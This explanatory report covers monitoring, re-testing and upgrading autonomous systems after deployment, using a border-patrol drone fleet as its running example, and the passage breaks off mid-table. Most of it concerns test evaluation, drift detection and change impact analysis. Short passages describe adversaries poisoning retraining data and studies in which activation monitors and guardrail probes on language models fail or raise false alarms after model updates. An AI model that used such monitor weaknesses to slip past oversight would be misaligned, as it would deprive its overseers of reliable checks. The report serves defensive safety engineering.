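# Monitoring, re-testing and upgrading autonomous systems after deployment

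## Why test results stop applying after a system is fielded

An autonomous system, such as a patrol drone or a driverless taxi, carries out a task without a person steering it from moment to moment. Its builder tests it before it enters service, and for military systems the government does too. After that, the system and its surroundings change as winter comes, a technician replaces a camera, or the manufacturer sends out new software. Monitoring, re-testing and upgrading are ways to find out whether the conclusions of the original tests still hold, and to act when they don't.

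The US National Academies' *Test and Evaluation of DAF AI-Enabled Systems* (2023), a chapter of a review for the Air Force, concludes that the traditional test process worked well for most weapon systems for 70 years but fails for AI. In that process, engineers first ran developmental tests to check that an aircraft flew safely and met its technical specification. Representative crews then tried to complete realistic missions in operational tests. An aircraft that failed went back to the engineers. Once an aircraft could perform all its intended missions, the Air Force declared full operational capability, and development and testing ended.

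### Terms and a running example

The US Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) distinguishes autonomy, in which a person delegates a task to a machine, from machine learning, in which software learns its rules from data instead of having a programmer write them. A learning-enabled system has at least one part trained on data, such as an image detector, but the rest may be ordinary code.

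Verification means checking that a system meets its specification. Validation means checking that it does what its users need in the conditions where they use it. A drone that detects vehicles in daylight, as specified, passes verification, but it fails validation if the guards who bought it fly mostly at night. Test and evaluation (T&E) is the military term for measuring a system's performance and judging whether it is good enough.

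A vehicle's configuration is the exact set of software versions, model weights (the numbers set during training), hardware, calibration values and settings on board. Its operating domain is the range of conditions it is approved to work in, such as weather, terrain, speed and kinds of target. A regression is something that worked before a change and fails after it. Revalidation means showing, after a change, that earlier conclusions about the system still hold.

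Suppose a border agency owns 100 patrol drones. Each has a camera, a learned detector that finds vehicles and people in the image, a tracker that links detections from one frame to the next, a planner that sets the route, and an autopilot that controls the motors. Each drone flies five hours a day, so the fleet flies 500 hours a day and 182,500 hours a year. Before the agency fielded the drones, the builder flew 2,000 hours of tests over dry farmland in daylight, and the detector found 95 percent of the vehicles.

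That 95 percent holds only for the drone in one configuration and one range of conditions. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of research on robots and other machines that act physically, ties every claim of trustworthiness to a particular configuration, set of tasks, physical body, environment, division of authority and set of evidence. By that standard, even "indoor operation" is too vague a description of an operating domain, because it omits details such as the payload and how close people come.

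Tests can also miss rare faults even if nothing changes after fielding. A fault that appears on average once in 10,000 flight hours has about an 82 percent chance of not appearing in 2,000 hours of testing (e^−0.2 ≈ 0.82). A fleet that flies a total of 500 hours a day would encounter it about every 20 days. The Department of Defense continues testing after a system enters service partly because many of the failures with grave consequences are very rare.

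### Five kinds of change

The drone's surroundings can change even if nobody modifies the drone. Suppose the detector finds 95 percent of vehicles on dry ground but only 70 percent on snow. When 40 percent of the traffic is on snow, the overall rate drops to 85 percent (0.6 × 95 + 0.4 × 70). The 95 percent result still holds for dry ground, but the fleet no longer operates only there. People can cause the same shift by using a system in new ways. The Department of Defense's precedent is the GBU-12, a laser-guided bomb designed for static targets such as buildings, which aircrews later learned to use against moving vehicles. With an ordinary weapon, the crew works out whether a new use succeeds, but an autonomous system has no crew continuously in control, so that work falls largely to testers.

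Adversaries are also part of a system's surroundings, but unlike snow, they look for its weak spots. A detector that averages 95 percent may still almost never pick out one pattern of tarpaulin, and smugglers need to find only that pattern. They may also jam the satellite navigation signal. The same guidebook describes a similar case, in which a surveillance aircraft designed for a low-intensity conflict depends on GPS and then has to work in a larger war where GPS is unavailable. If the agency retrains its detector on footage from the field, smugglers can also try to corrupt that footage. The National Academies' *Evolution of Test and Evaluation in Future AI-Based DAF Systems* (2023) warns that corrupted or poisoned data can significantly reduce a model's performance, which is worst when nobody notices the attack.

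Owners make software and model updates on purpose, usually to improve something. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026), a paper on robots that improve themselves, points out that a version that is better overall can still fail on cases the previous version solved. Even a small update, such as new firmware or a new version of a library that the planner depends on, can make earlier test results unreliable. A few systems also keep learning while in use, so a test result describes them only as they were when tested. The Department of Defense gives the hypothetical example of a ground vehicle that gets stuck on fallen branches and teaches itself to avoid brown surfaces. The change may be barely perceptible, but it could affect how the vehicle handles all other brown terrain. Most models stay fixed between updates, and in September 2025 the department described systems that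 keep learning as not yet widespread.

Hardware changes include replacement sensors, new payloads and simple recalibration. If the agency's camera supplier discontinues a model and the substitute has a wider lens, a distant truck covers fewer pixels than any truck in the detector's tests. Hardware changes are also harder to reverse than software changes. Engineers can reinstall last month's detector in minutes, but *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* notes that replacing a gripper can invalidate a robot's behaviour in a way that no software rollback can repair.

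Restarts are easy to overlook because they change what the drone has in memory but not its software, its hardware or the weather. A drone whose computer reboots in mid-flight may lose track of the vehicle it was following and lose its record of which fields it has searched, and its autopilot may set the place where it restarted as its return point. If every test flight began with a clean start on the ground, the results don't show how the drone will behave in this situation. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* therefore treats permission to operate as something to check throughout a mission, not just at start-up. After a failure, a machine should re-establish the preconditions of its task before it resumes.

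The agency knows in advance when it will install a new detector or camera, so it can test first. Changes in the weather or in smugglers' behavior come without warning, and an in-flight reboot may leave only a line in a log. According to the survey, a claim about a system can become invalid without an obvious failure, so re-testing after planned changes is not enough.

### Why learned parts make it harder

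All five kinds of change can also disrupt ordinary software. The US Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) nevertheless treats learned components differently from AI that consists of rules written by people. For a tester, rule-based AI is "just software", and standard methods apply.

One difficulty is that nobody can fully specify what a learned component should do. Engineers use machine learning when they cannot express the desired behaviour as program logic. They train a truck detector, for example, because they cannot describe what a truck looks like in every light and from every angle. A large set of labelled images takes the place of a specification, and a model can label those images correctly by relying on the wrong features. One Department of Defense example is a vision component that triggers a stop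 whenever it detects a certain shade of red, whatever the shape; such a component would do well on pictures of stop signs.

The missing specification, which testers call the oracle problem, causes difficulty again after an update. *Constrained Co-evolutionary Metamorphic Differential Testing for Autonomous Systems with an Interpretability Approach* (2025) lists it among the main obstacles to testing updated autonomous systems, because it is often hard to establish whether a driving system's changed behaviour is an improvement or a decline. For example, if the new planner gives a parked lorry more room but takes longer over the route, somebody has to decide which matters more.

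Test results may also fail to predict how a system will behave in conditions between those tested. Engineers who have measured a wing's lift at 20 and 30 metres per second can calculate it at 25. The Department of Defense's AI guidebook stresses that when a system can face a very large number of situations, comprehensive testing is feasible only if testers can describe the limits within which it will work, interpolate between their test points and extrapolate beyond them. Machine learning has no predictive theory that would let them do this, and small changes in the input often produce unpredictable behaviour, so a detector that finds a truck at noon and at dusk may miss it at four o'clock.

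Testers also cannot try every combination of weather, terrain, clutter, threats and teammates. The department's autonomy guidebook puts the number of possible combinations in the billions to trillions. For example, twelve factors with six settings each give 6^12, or about 2.2 billion, combinations. At one minute per combination, the entire drone fleet would need roughly 200 years to fly through them.

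The contrast with ordinary code can be overstated. The National Academies' committee notes that most current models are deterministic, in that the same image always yields the same answer. The randomness comes from sensor noise, dropouts and weather, and there is no theory of how the model responds to them. The Department of Defense also concedes that large handwritten programs can be nearly impossible to analyse comprehensively. Instead of interpolating between test results, testers can sample situations from the expected operating domain and report a success rate with a margin of error. That rate applies only to the range of situations they sampled from, so it is no longer evidence of how the fleet is performing once the surroundings move outside that range.

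The remaining difficulty is that the parts of a system depend on each other's errors. *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (Sculley, Holt and colleagues, 2015), the classic account by a group of Google engineers, sums this up as "Changing Anything Changes Everything". A model mixes its inputs, so if the values of one input shift, retraining may change the weight the model gives to all the others. The paper argues from experience with live prediction systems, and its examples involve things like web pages and product databases, so it is evidence that the problem exists but does not measure how often it affects vehicles.

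Improving one part of a system can make the whole system worse. Suppose a system has two detectors and misses a vehicle only when both miss it. Out of 1,000 vehicles, each detector misses 100, and 10 of these are the same vehicles, so the system misses 10. Engineers then replace one detector with a new version that misses only 50. If the other detector also misses all 50 of those vehicles, the system now misses 50, five times as many as before, even though the new detector misses half as many as the one it replaced.

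One part of a system can also come to depend on another part's faults. Sculley and colleagues describe an input signal that was mis-calibrated when engineers trained the model that uses it. The model has probably been fitted to the error, so correcting the signal makes the model's output worse. Something similar could happen in the patrol drone even if its tracker were ordinary code. Suppose the old detector reported inflated confidence scores, and the tracker's programmers chose to discard anything below 0.6. A new detector with accurate scores gives a distant truck 0.5, so the tracker discards the truck, even though neither part is faulty by itself.

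A good benchmark score for one part is weak evidence that the whole vehicle behaves correctly. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) follows information from the sensors through perception and planning to physical action, and notes that uncertainty and assumptions can get lost or altered at each boundary. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* adds that parts engineers have individually verified can still fail to form a trustworthy system if their assumptions are incompatible.

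### The revalidation cycle

If results expire, testing has to become a loop. The survey gives it in this form:

validate → deploy → monitor → diagnose → restrict or update → revalidate

In the drone fleet, the loop might start with the builder validating the drones for dry farmland in daylight and the agency deploying them there. In December, staff who review a sample of the footage find that the detector is missing vehicles. They have to diagnose the cause carefully, because snow and a fogged lens can produce the same symptom. Retraining would help with the snow, but it would do harm if the lens were fogged. The new model would be fitted to foggy images, and cleaning the lens would then make it less accurate, much as correcting the signal did at Google.

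Suppose the problem is snow. The agency's quickest response is to bar flights over snow-covered ground. It loses coverage, but the drones are again flying only in conditions that the original tests covered, so the 95 percent figure applies again. Meanwhile, the builder retrains the detector with images of vehicles in snow. The retrained detector then needs testing on dry ground as well as on snow, because retraining may have made it worse at something it used to do well. The National Academies' committee asks for testing under both the earlier and the newly observed conditions.

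In the loop, engineers connect each change or incident to the particular claims, assumptions and tests it affects. They do not have to repeat all the original tests after every observation, which would be unworkable. Five test drones flying five hours a day would need 80 days to repeat the 2,000-hour campaign, and a builder that updates its detector every month would have shipped two more versions before the results for the first one came in.

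## Monitoring the system in use

The revalidation cycle can't start until someone notices a change. At the border agency, staff noticed one while looking through footage in December, and by then the drones might have been missing vehicles for weeks. A monitor is software that checks a running system for signs of trouble and raises an alarm. Some monitors run on board and react within a second (a few can take control of the vehicle), while others run in an office and analyze a month of records from the whole fleet.

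Alexander (2023), in *DOT&E Initiatives for Adequate Test and Evaluation of AI-Enabled Systems*, listed monitoring drift among the goals of the Pentagon's operational test office. Drift is a change over time in the inputs a system receives or in how well it performs on them. There is still little research on it. Mirto, D'Agati and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Component Testing*, found that only 14 of 262 papers on validating AI systems that act over many steps dealt mainly with whether a system stays valid over time.

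### Detectors of unfamiliar inputs

One kind of monitor checks each image the learned model receives and raises an alarm if it differs too much from the training images. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, built a simple one for a model that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft. It computes four properties of each image: brightness, colour saturation, amount of edge detail, and entropy (roughly, how varied the pixels are). If any of the four is more extreme than in nearly all the training images, the monitor rejects the image. On the patrol drones, a monitor like this would probably react to snow, which is much brighter than dry farmland.

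However, the pictures that are unfamiliar are not necessarily the ones the model gets wrong. The runway model made an error on 20 percent of 2,212 test pictures, and the monitor caught only a fifth of those errors, because most of those pictures looked ordinary. It also rejected pictures that the model had handled correctly, and these made up 15 percent of the whole set. When the researchers added mild noise to the pictures, the monitor rejected almost all of them, although the model was still right on about two thirds.

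A second design reads values from inside the model. Dario and colleagues recorded the ranges these values took when the model was right, and their monitor raised an alarm when a new picture produced values outside those ranges. It caught about as many errors as the first monitor with fewer than half the false alarms. But it did badly on noisy pictures. Under the heaviest noise, the model was wrong on 82 percent of pictures, and the monitor caught about one in 17 of those errors. The researchers suggest such monitors are sensitive to whatever disturbs the model, since they depend on its internal values.

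They then combined both monitors with a check that the aircraft's position and attitude were within the approved landing approach. The combination caught about half the errors, but 31 percent of the pictures in the set were handled correctly and still rejected. The researchers consider that too many for a safety-critical system.

### Checks against written rules

A rule monitor takes measured quantities, such as speed or altitude, and checks them against a rule that engineers have written down. They often use temporal logic, a notation for statements about what must hold over time. *FixDrive* (2025), for example, writes a speed limit as □(speed < 60), meaning that the speed stays below 60 km/h at every moment. A rule for the patrol drones might be:

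G(link lost → F[0,30] returning)

Whenever a drone loses its radio link, it must start returning to base within 30 seconds. In the formula for this rule, G means "always" and F[0,30] means "at some moment in the next 30 seconds". The monitor starts a clock when the link drops and reports a violation if the clock reaches 30 seconds before the drone starts returning.

In signal temporal logic, the version for measured signals, a monitor can also output a margin. *ScenicRules* (2026) explains that the margin is positive when the system meets the rule and negative when it breaks it. For the rule "always stay above 60 metres", the margin is the lowest altitude minus 60. A drone that records altitudes of 80, 72, 63 and 75 metres has a margin of 3, so the agency can see that the drone came close to breaking the rule.

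Rules fail when they are badly written or cover the wrong thing. The radio rule above would report a drone that lost its link for two seconds, got it back and carried on with its patrol. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) tested monitors in simulated driving. A monitor that checked only driving safety detected none of the faults that spoiled the mission, such as entering a restricted zone. A monitor with mission rules detected 41 percent of them, but it checked only the present moment, and missions succeeded no more often than without a monitor. A rule also depends on its inputs, so a monitor cannot detect a breach of "stay 50 metres from people" if the detector misses the person.

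Cao, Deng and Kersting (2026), in *Blind to What They Can Fix*, found the same weakness in software. They had AI models write programs for games, a simulated cloud service and office applications, along with checks on each program's assumptions, and then changed the environment. In four of five test domains, the checks missed between 52 and 89 percent of the resulting failures. A cruder rule, which raised an alarm when successes fell below half their normal number, missed only 7 to 9 percent in three of those four domains. This suggests it's worth measuring both whether each step followed the rules and whether the job got done, at least where the system can observe its own success.

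### Disagreement between sensors

If a vehicle has two sensors that cover the same area, a monitor can compare their outputs. It matches the objects one sensor detects with those the other detects and raises an alarm when too many have no match.

A monitor that flags disagreements between two detectors cannot catch an object that both miss. In *Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving*, Cao, Jaber and colleagues (2026) ran a camera detector and a lidar (laser ranging) detector separately on the same street recordings, which contained 187,544 labelled objects. Both detectors found 37.8 percent of the objects, only one found 31.0 percent, and neither found 31.2 percent. The share that both missed rose with distance, from 5 percent within 10 metres to 58 percent beyond 50 metres.

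The middle group is also a problem, because much of the disagreement comes from the ordinary limits of healthy sensors. Small objects like traffic cones, for example, were much more likely than trucks to show up only on camera. A useful monitor therefore has to raise an alarm when disagreement is above the normal level for the object's type and distance.

Disagreement between sensors also doesn't reveal which one is wrong. *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving* (2026) proposes predicting the current scene from the previous few moments and the vehicle's own motion, and suspecting the sensor that is further from the prediction. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (Possenti, Cianca and colleagues, 2026) points out that merging sensor data can hide a degraded sensor without identifying it. The vehicle keeps working, but it no longer has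 a backup sensor.

### Fleet-wide safety indicators

Some problems cannot be detected by looking at any one vehicle alone. UL 4600 is a safety standard for products that operate without human supervision. Its third edition extended it to driverless trucks, as UL Standards & Engagement announced in *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (2023). The standard requires an assurance case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the product is safe enough for a stated use. It also requires safety performance indicators that test the argument against experience.

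*A More Precise Definition for ANSI/UL 4600 Safety Performance Indicators (SPIs)* (Koopman and Kane, 2021) defines an indicator as a measured quantity with a threshold, tied to a specific claim in the assurance case. "Camera 1 misses 1 percent of pedestrians" is only a measurement. It becomes an indicator once engineers work out how many misses the vehicle can tolerate, given its other sensors, and which claim fails if there are more.

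Suppose the agency's assurance case allows one near miss with another aircraft per 10,000 flight hours. The fleet flies 15,000 hours in a 30-day month, so the agency should expect 1.5 near misses. Two in a month is not unusual. If the true rate were the allowed one, five or more would happen in only about 2 percent of months, so five is good evidence that the true rate is higher, even if no drone had more than one.

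The standard distinguishes lagging indicators, such as collisions, from leading indicators, such as unexpected activations of a fail-safe, which can give warning before anyone is hurt. Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues (2024), in *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators*, note that the standard does not accept lagging indicators alone. They also stress that an indicator can stay within its threshold even when the claim it is used to check is false. They suggest looking for accidents that happened without warning from any lower-level indicator, because each one exposes a gap in the set of indicators. When an indicator crosses its threshold, the response can range from lowering speeds to grounding the fleet.

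Indicators can also change how much confidence engineers place in a claim. *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (Herd and Heinemann, 2026) describes a method in which confidence rises while there are no violations and drops promptly when one occurs. Herd and Heinemann tried the method on a simulated detector of traffic cones.

### Measuring without correct answers

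Many indicators need correct labels, which are scarce in the field. During testing, engineers knew where every truck was because they had placed the trucks themselves. On patrol, a truck that the detector misses leaves no entry in the log, so somebody has to watch the footage to find it. At one frame a second, the fleet records 1.8 million frames a day. A reviewer who spends ten seconds on each frame gets through 2,880 in an eight-hour shift, or 0.16 percent of the day's frames.

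Operators therefore rely on substitutes. They can easily log every time a person intervenes, but the count depends on the person as well as the drone. If the agency asks each operator to watch ten drones instead of two, interventions will probably fall even if the drones get worse. Near misses are more common than collisions, so operators can use them to detect problems sooner, but the drone often has to measure them with the same sensors that may be at fault. Reviewing footage later is more reliable but slower. Reviewers need to include randomly chosen frames, because if they look only at frames that set off an alarm, they will miss every failure that didn't trigger one.

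Lost communications distort all of these counts. A drone usually can't transmit all its video, so it sends summaries and stores the rest. When it flies behind a hill or into jamming, the summaries stop too, often when it is most likely to be in trouble. Suppose the drones have 2 faults per 100 hours with a working link and 10 per 100 hours without one, and are out of contact for a tenth of their flying time. The office sees a rate of 2, but the true rate is 2.8 (0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 10). Downloading the stored records after landing corrects the figure, unless the drone has overwritten them or crashed. The agency should also compare hours flown with hours of records received, and count the missing hours as unknown instead of fault-free.

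### Detecting drift with CUSUM

Daily counts vary by chance, so a bad day proves little, but a run of slightly bad days may mean that something has changed. The cumulative sum rule, or CUSUM, adds up the evidence:

S(t) = max(0, S(t−1) + x(t) − k), with an alarm when S(t) reaches h

Here x(t) is the measurement for day t, k is the tolerable amount, and S starts at zero. S rises on days when the measurement is above k and falls on days when it is below k. It can't fall below zero, so a long run of low measurements can't hide a later rise.

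Suppose staff watch random footage each day until they have counted 100 vehicles, and record how many the detector missed. It normally misses 5 on average, but if a fifth of the traffic is on snow, where it misses 30 percent, the average rises to 10 (0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 30). The agency sets k at 7, between these two averages, and h at 8. Snow falls on day 6.

| Day | Missed vehicles, x(t) | x(t) − k | S(t) |
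|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | −2 | 0 |
| 2 | 6 | −1 | 0 |
| 3 | 4 | −3 | 0 |
| 4 | 8 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 5 | −2 | 0 |
| 6 | 9 | 2 | 2 |
| 7 | 11 | 4 | 6 |
| 8 | 8 | 1 | 7 |
| 9 | 12 | 5 | 12 |

The alarm comes on day 9, the fourth day of snow. With the threshold h at 5, it would have come on day 7, but a lower threshold also means more false alarms. If the detector misses each vehicle independently of the others, h = 5 takes 2.3 days on average to detect the snow and gives a false alarm about every four months in unchanged conditions, while h = 8 takes 3.3 days and gives one about every two and a half years.

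A simpler rule that raises an alarm on any single day with 12 or more misses would detect the snow about as quickly as the rule with h = 8, but it would give a false alarm roughly every eight months. In practice, misses come in clusters, for instance when a convoy drives through fog, so both rules would give false alarms more often than calculated here.

*Synchronous Verified Semantic Caching* (2026) tried the Page-Hinkley test, a close relative of CUSUM, on labelled customer-service data. The test detected a known shift at example 664 of 1,106 and raised no alarm on a second dataset that had no such shift. These results are encouraging, but they cover only two datasets, and the test needed correct labels, which a drone fleet mostly lacks.

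### The cost of false alarms

CUSUM makes one decision a day, but an on-board monitor may make one every second, so its error rate must be much lower. At one frame a second, a monitor that wrongly flags 1 percent of frames raises 36 false alarms an hour (3,600 × 0.01). Across the drone fleet, that would be 18,000 false alarms a day. If there is one real failure per hour and the monitor always catches it, only one alarm in 37 is real, and operators will soon ignore them. To limit false alarms to one per drone per five-hour day, the monitor could wrongly flag no more than one frame in 18,000.

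One remedy is to wait for several flagged frames in a row, although requiring three would delay a genuine alarm by two seconds. If errors were independent, three false flags in a row would happen by chance about once in 280 hours. They are likely to be more frequent than that, because frames a second apart show nearly the same scene, and whatever caused an error in one is probably still there in the next.

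Another remedy is to require two different signs of trouble before raising an alarm. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) combines a score for unfamiliar camera images with a score for erratic planned movements. When both scores had to cross their thresholds, the monitor still predicted 91 percent of the robot's failures and raised far fewer false alarms than when either score was enough. Requiring only one score gave earlier warning, which may be better when a failure could injure someone.

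### How well alarms predict failures

Recent robot experiments often set the alarm threshold from successful runs. *Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling* (2026), for instance, uses the highest alarm score from 19 successful runs as the threshold. Another successful run under the same conditions then has at most a 5 percent chance of causing a false alarm.

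That guarantee depends on conditions staying the same, and some false alarm rates elsewhere have been much higher than 5 percent. In *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies* (2026), one detector raised an alarm on about 60 percent of successful real-world runs. In *RESCUE* (2026), Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues set several monitors to a 5 percent false alarm rate on one group of simulated robot-arm runs and tested them on others. A monitor that checked whether the arm was still making progress had a rate of about 7 percent, and one that read the model's internal values averaged 26.5 percent.

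Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues also asked whether acting on the alarms did any good. They collected 1,562 simulated runs, 262 of which failed, and calculated what would happen if each alarm stopped the arm and started the task again. Stopping a doomed run early saves time, but stopping a good run wastes a reset and the work already done. The highest false-alarm rate at which the monitor breaks even is:

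f* = p/(1 − p) × (average saving per failure ÷ cost of a false alarm)

where p is the share of runs that fail. In one of the two main conditions, p was 0.137. The progress monitor caught 88 percent of failures, but on average only at step 133 of 220, so it saved just 0.079 of a reset per failure. A false alarm cost 1.24 resets. The break-even rate was therefore about 1 percent (0.159 × 0.079 ÷ 1.24), and the monitor's actual rate was 7.25 percent. Even a perfect detector that recognised every failure at the first step could afford only 2.0 to 3.3 percent across the two main conditions, and in neither of them did any monitor clearly do better than never intervening.

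Monitors can still help. When the researchers weakened the robot's model so that it failed more often, the monitor that read the model's internal values did better than never intervening in three of six tests. The severity of a failure matters too. Every failure in the experiment was a robot running out of time, so nothing got broken. If a failure means a crashed drone, preventing it saves far more, and the agency can accept many more false alarms. The result also depends on what the system does after an alarm. When an alarm triggered a short recovery movement instead of a full restart, the net loss shrank by a factor of 3 to 13.

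The experiment also shows that published accuracy scores can mislead. Every failed run lasted the full 220 steps, so a timer alone could separate failures from successes perfectly. The progress monitor scored 0.979 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, but only 0.637 when the researchers limited it to the early part of each run. Much of its higher score came from the longer duration of failed runs.

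### Recalibrating a monitor when the model changes

A monitor that reads a model's internal values or confidence scores depends on that model. Suppose the scores on normal frames follow a bell curve and the threshold flags the top 1 percent. If a retrained detector raises all the scores by one standard deviation, the same threshold flags 9 percent of normal frames, and the drone's false alarms rise from 36 an hour to about 330, even if the new detector is better. If the scores moved down instead, the monitor would raise fewer alarms and start missing real failures, which is harder to notice.

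The clearest measurements come from language models, where small classifiers use a model's internal values to flag harmful requests. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, set such classifiers to flag 1 percent of harmless requests and then updated the models. The false-alarm rate at least doubled in 10 of 18 comparisons and reached 15.12 percent in the worst case. The classifiers still ranked harmful requests above harmless ones almost as well as before, so a test of ranking alone would have missed the problem. In the first nine comparisons, where the problem was most common, resetting the threshold using stored harmless requests brought the rate back to its target.

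Sometimes the ranking fails too. Duan (2026) found in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* that further training of a language model clearly degraded 43 to 54 percent of the monitors that read it, depending on the training method. Quantization, which stores the weights less precisely to save memory, degraded only 1 to 3 percent. Duan repaired the monitors by mapping the new model's internal values back onto the old ones, but Shire and Kim found that this kind of mapping often left the false-alarm rate off target. A vehicle's detector is a different kind of model, so these percentages may not carry over, but the cause is the same.

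For the drones, the builder could keep a few thousand frames from normal flights, run the new detector on them and set the threshold at the score that only 1 percent of the frames exceed. It should leave out frames that the new detector gets wrong, or the monitor will learn to treat those errors as normal. The builder also needs some labelled failures to check that the monitor still catches them at the new threshold.

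Other monitors need different adjustments, though an altitude rule that uses GPS can stay as it is. A brightness monitor needs new reference images, because otherwise it would keep rejecting snow after the builder had trained the detector to handle it. UL 4600 requires builders to consider whether an update calls for new indicators and to record which configuration each measurement came from, so that data from the old and new detectors don't get mixed. The CUSUM rule also needs a new k. If the new detector misses only 3 vehicles in 100 and later misses 6, its miss rate has doubled, but with k still at 7 the alarm could take months to sound.

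## Deciding what must be re-tested after a change

Retraining the drone's detector can cause errors in its monitors, even if the monitors themselves haven't changed. Engineers use change impact analysis to find such side effects before a new version flies. They list what changed, trace everything that depends on it, and find the claims in the assurance case whose evidence relied on any of those parts. They then decide whether to test only those claims or the whole system.

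Written as a formula, a claim c needs new evidence if

E(c) ∩ R(Δ) ≠ ∅

Here Δ is the set of changed parts. R(Δ) contains those parts and everything that depends on them, directly or through other parts. E(c) is the set of parts that the evidence for claim c relied on. If R(Δ) and E(c) share any part, the old test result doesn't cover the new version.

### A new detector on the patrol drone

Suppose that in January the builder wants to send the fleet a detector it has retrained with images of vehicles in snow. Engineers should list the changes by comparing the old and new software packages file by file instead of relying on the release notes, because a retraining run can introduce unintended changes. Here the comparison shows new weights, as expected, but also a newer version of the library that resizes the camera images.

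Some dependencies follow the flow of data. The tracker uses the detector's boxes and confidence scores, the planner uses the tracker's output, and one of the monitors reads the detector's internal values. Others are easier to miss. Suppose the detector and the planner share a processor, which has one second to run both on each frame. The old detector took 0.6 seconds and the planner takes 0.3. The new detector takes 0.8, so each frame needs 1.1 seconds and the frames start to queue. After five and a half minutes, the planner is using information that is 30 seconds old. If the message that the radio link has failed waits in the same queue, the drone will break the rule that it must start returning within 30 seconds, even if the new detector passes every accuracy test.

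The engineers then go through the assurance case claim by claim:

| Claim | Parts the evidence relied on | Does the change reach it? | New test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finds 95 percent of vehicles on dry farmland in daylight | Camera, detector | Yes, directly | Replay footage from the original tests |
| Stays 50 metres from people | Detector, tracker, planner | Yes, through the tracker | Replay, then flights near volunteers |
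| Starts returning within 30 seconds of losing the radio link | Planner, shared processor | Yes, through the processor | Bench test with the processor fully loaded |
| Monitor wrongly flags at most 1 percent of frames | Detector's internal values | Yes, directly | Reset the threshold on stored frames |
| Stays above 60 metres | Autopilot, altimeter | No | None |

The old evidence for the altitude claim still holds only because the autopilot runs on a separate processor. The builder also wants to add a claim to the assurance case about how well the detector finds vehicles on snow, which no earlier result covers.

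The replays and bench tests need no flying. If the remaining checks take 50 flight hours, five test drones can finish them in two days, while repeating the original campaign would take 80 days.

### Targeted or whole-system tests

A targeted test is only as reliable as the list of dependencies used to choose it. Sculley and colleagues at Google, writing about technical debt, warned of "undeclared consumers", programs that use a model's output without the model owner knowing. An analyst at the border agency, for example, might have written a script that plans staffing from the detector's daily vehicle counts, and the builder would not know it exists.

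Flying complete missions can expose a dependency that nobody listed. The extra testing is worth its cost if

q × d × F > W − T

where q is the probability that the change broke something outside the traced parts, d is the chance that the whole-system test would find the fault, F is the cost of the fault if it reached the fleet, and W and T are the costs of the whole-system and targeted tests. Suppose an hour of test flying costs $1,000 and a missed fault would cost $20 million. Repeating the full campaign then costs $1.95 million more than the 50-hour test. If it were certain to find the fault, it would pay off when q is above about 10 percent. But a fault that appears on average once in 10,000 flight hours has only an 18 percent chance of appearing in 2,000 hours, and in that case q would have to be above 54 percent.

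So a long campaign is a poor way to look for rare side effects. A shorter run of complete missions is often a reasonable compromise. A fault that appears on average once in 100 hours has an 86 percent chance (1 − e^−2) of appearing at least once in 200 hours of testing, at a tenth of the cost of the full campaign.

If the trace reaches nearly every claim, engineers have no smaller set of claims to re-test. That could happen if a single learned model did the work of the detector, the tracker and the planner, because any retraining would then affect almost everything the drone does.

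### Keeping the assurance case up to date

For this to work, the assurance case has to record which tests support each claim and which configuration the engineers tested. When a change affects a claim, the engineers mark that claim as open. The builder can hold back the update until new results close the claim, or release it with a restriction, such as keeping the drones away from villages until the test flights near volunteers are complete. The old results stay on file because they still support the claims about drones that haven't received the update, so during a rollout the agency in effect has two assurance cases.

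Small changes can also add up. A test on 1,000 vehicles measures a detection rate near 95 percent to within about 1.4 percentage points. If each of ten updates lowers the rate by half a point, each may well pass a comparison with the version before it, even though together they lower the rate from 95 to 90 percent. To catch this, engineers need to compare every new version with both its predecessor and the version they originally validated.

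### Re-testing under Directive 3000.09

The main rules on re-testing American weapons are in the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It covers autonomous weapons, which can select and engage targets without further action by an operator, and semi-autonomous weapons, which engage only targets that an operator has selected. It does not cover unarmed platforms such as the patrol drones, but it would apply if an army bought the same drone and armed it.

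Section 3 of the directive applies after initial operational testing, the trial under realistic conditions that precedes full service. From then on, the military must collect data on the weapon, and any further change must go through appropriate verification, validation and testing to ensure that critical safety features have not degraded. Testers should use automated tools such as simulation whenever feasible. They must also look for new operating states, which are modes or conditions such as searching or returning home. Each new or revised state needs its own tailored tests. If the state transition matrix changes, the whole weapon system may need another operational test.

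The Pentagon's operational test office directs most of this, so it has a good deal of discretion. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, summarizes the directive more strictly than it is written. In that summary, a system must be tested again after any change to its operating state, for example through machine learning. The directive says only that a changed matrix "may require" a whole-system test.

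Section 3 also concentrates on safety. A retrained detector that finds fewer tanks, but never mistakes anything else for a tank, might leave every critical safety feature intact and still make the weapon much less useful. The service that owns the weapon has to monitor for changes in its design or surroundings that call for more testing, but this monitoring also focuses on unintended engagements and interference by outsiders.

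### A transition matrix before and after an upgrade

A state transition matrix shows which operating states a system can move between. The method works for unarmed systems too, so the patrol drones can serve as an example. In the table below, 1 means a drone can move directly from the state on the left to the state at the top, and 0 means it can't.

| From / to | Searching | Tracking | Returning | Landed |
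|---|---|---|---|---|
| Searching | – | 1 | 1 | 0 |
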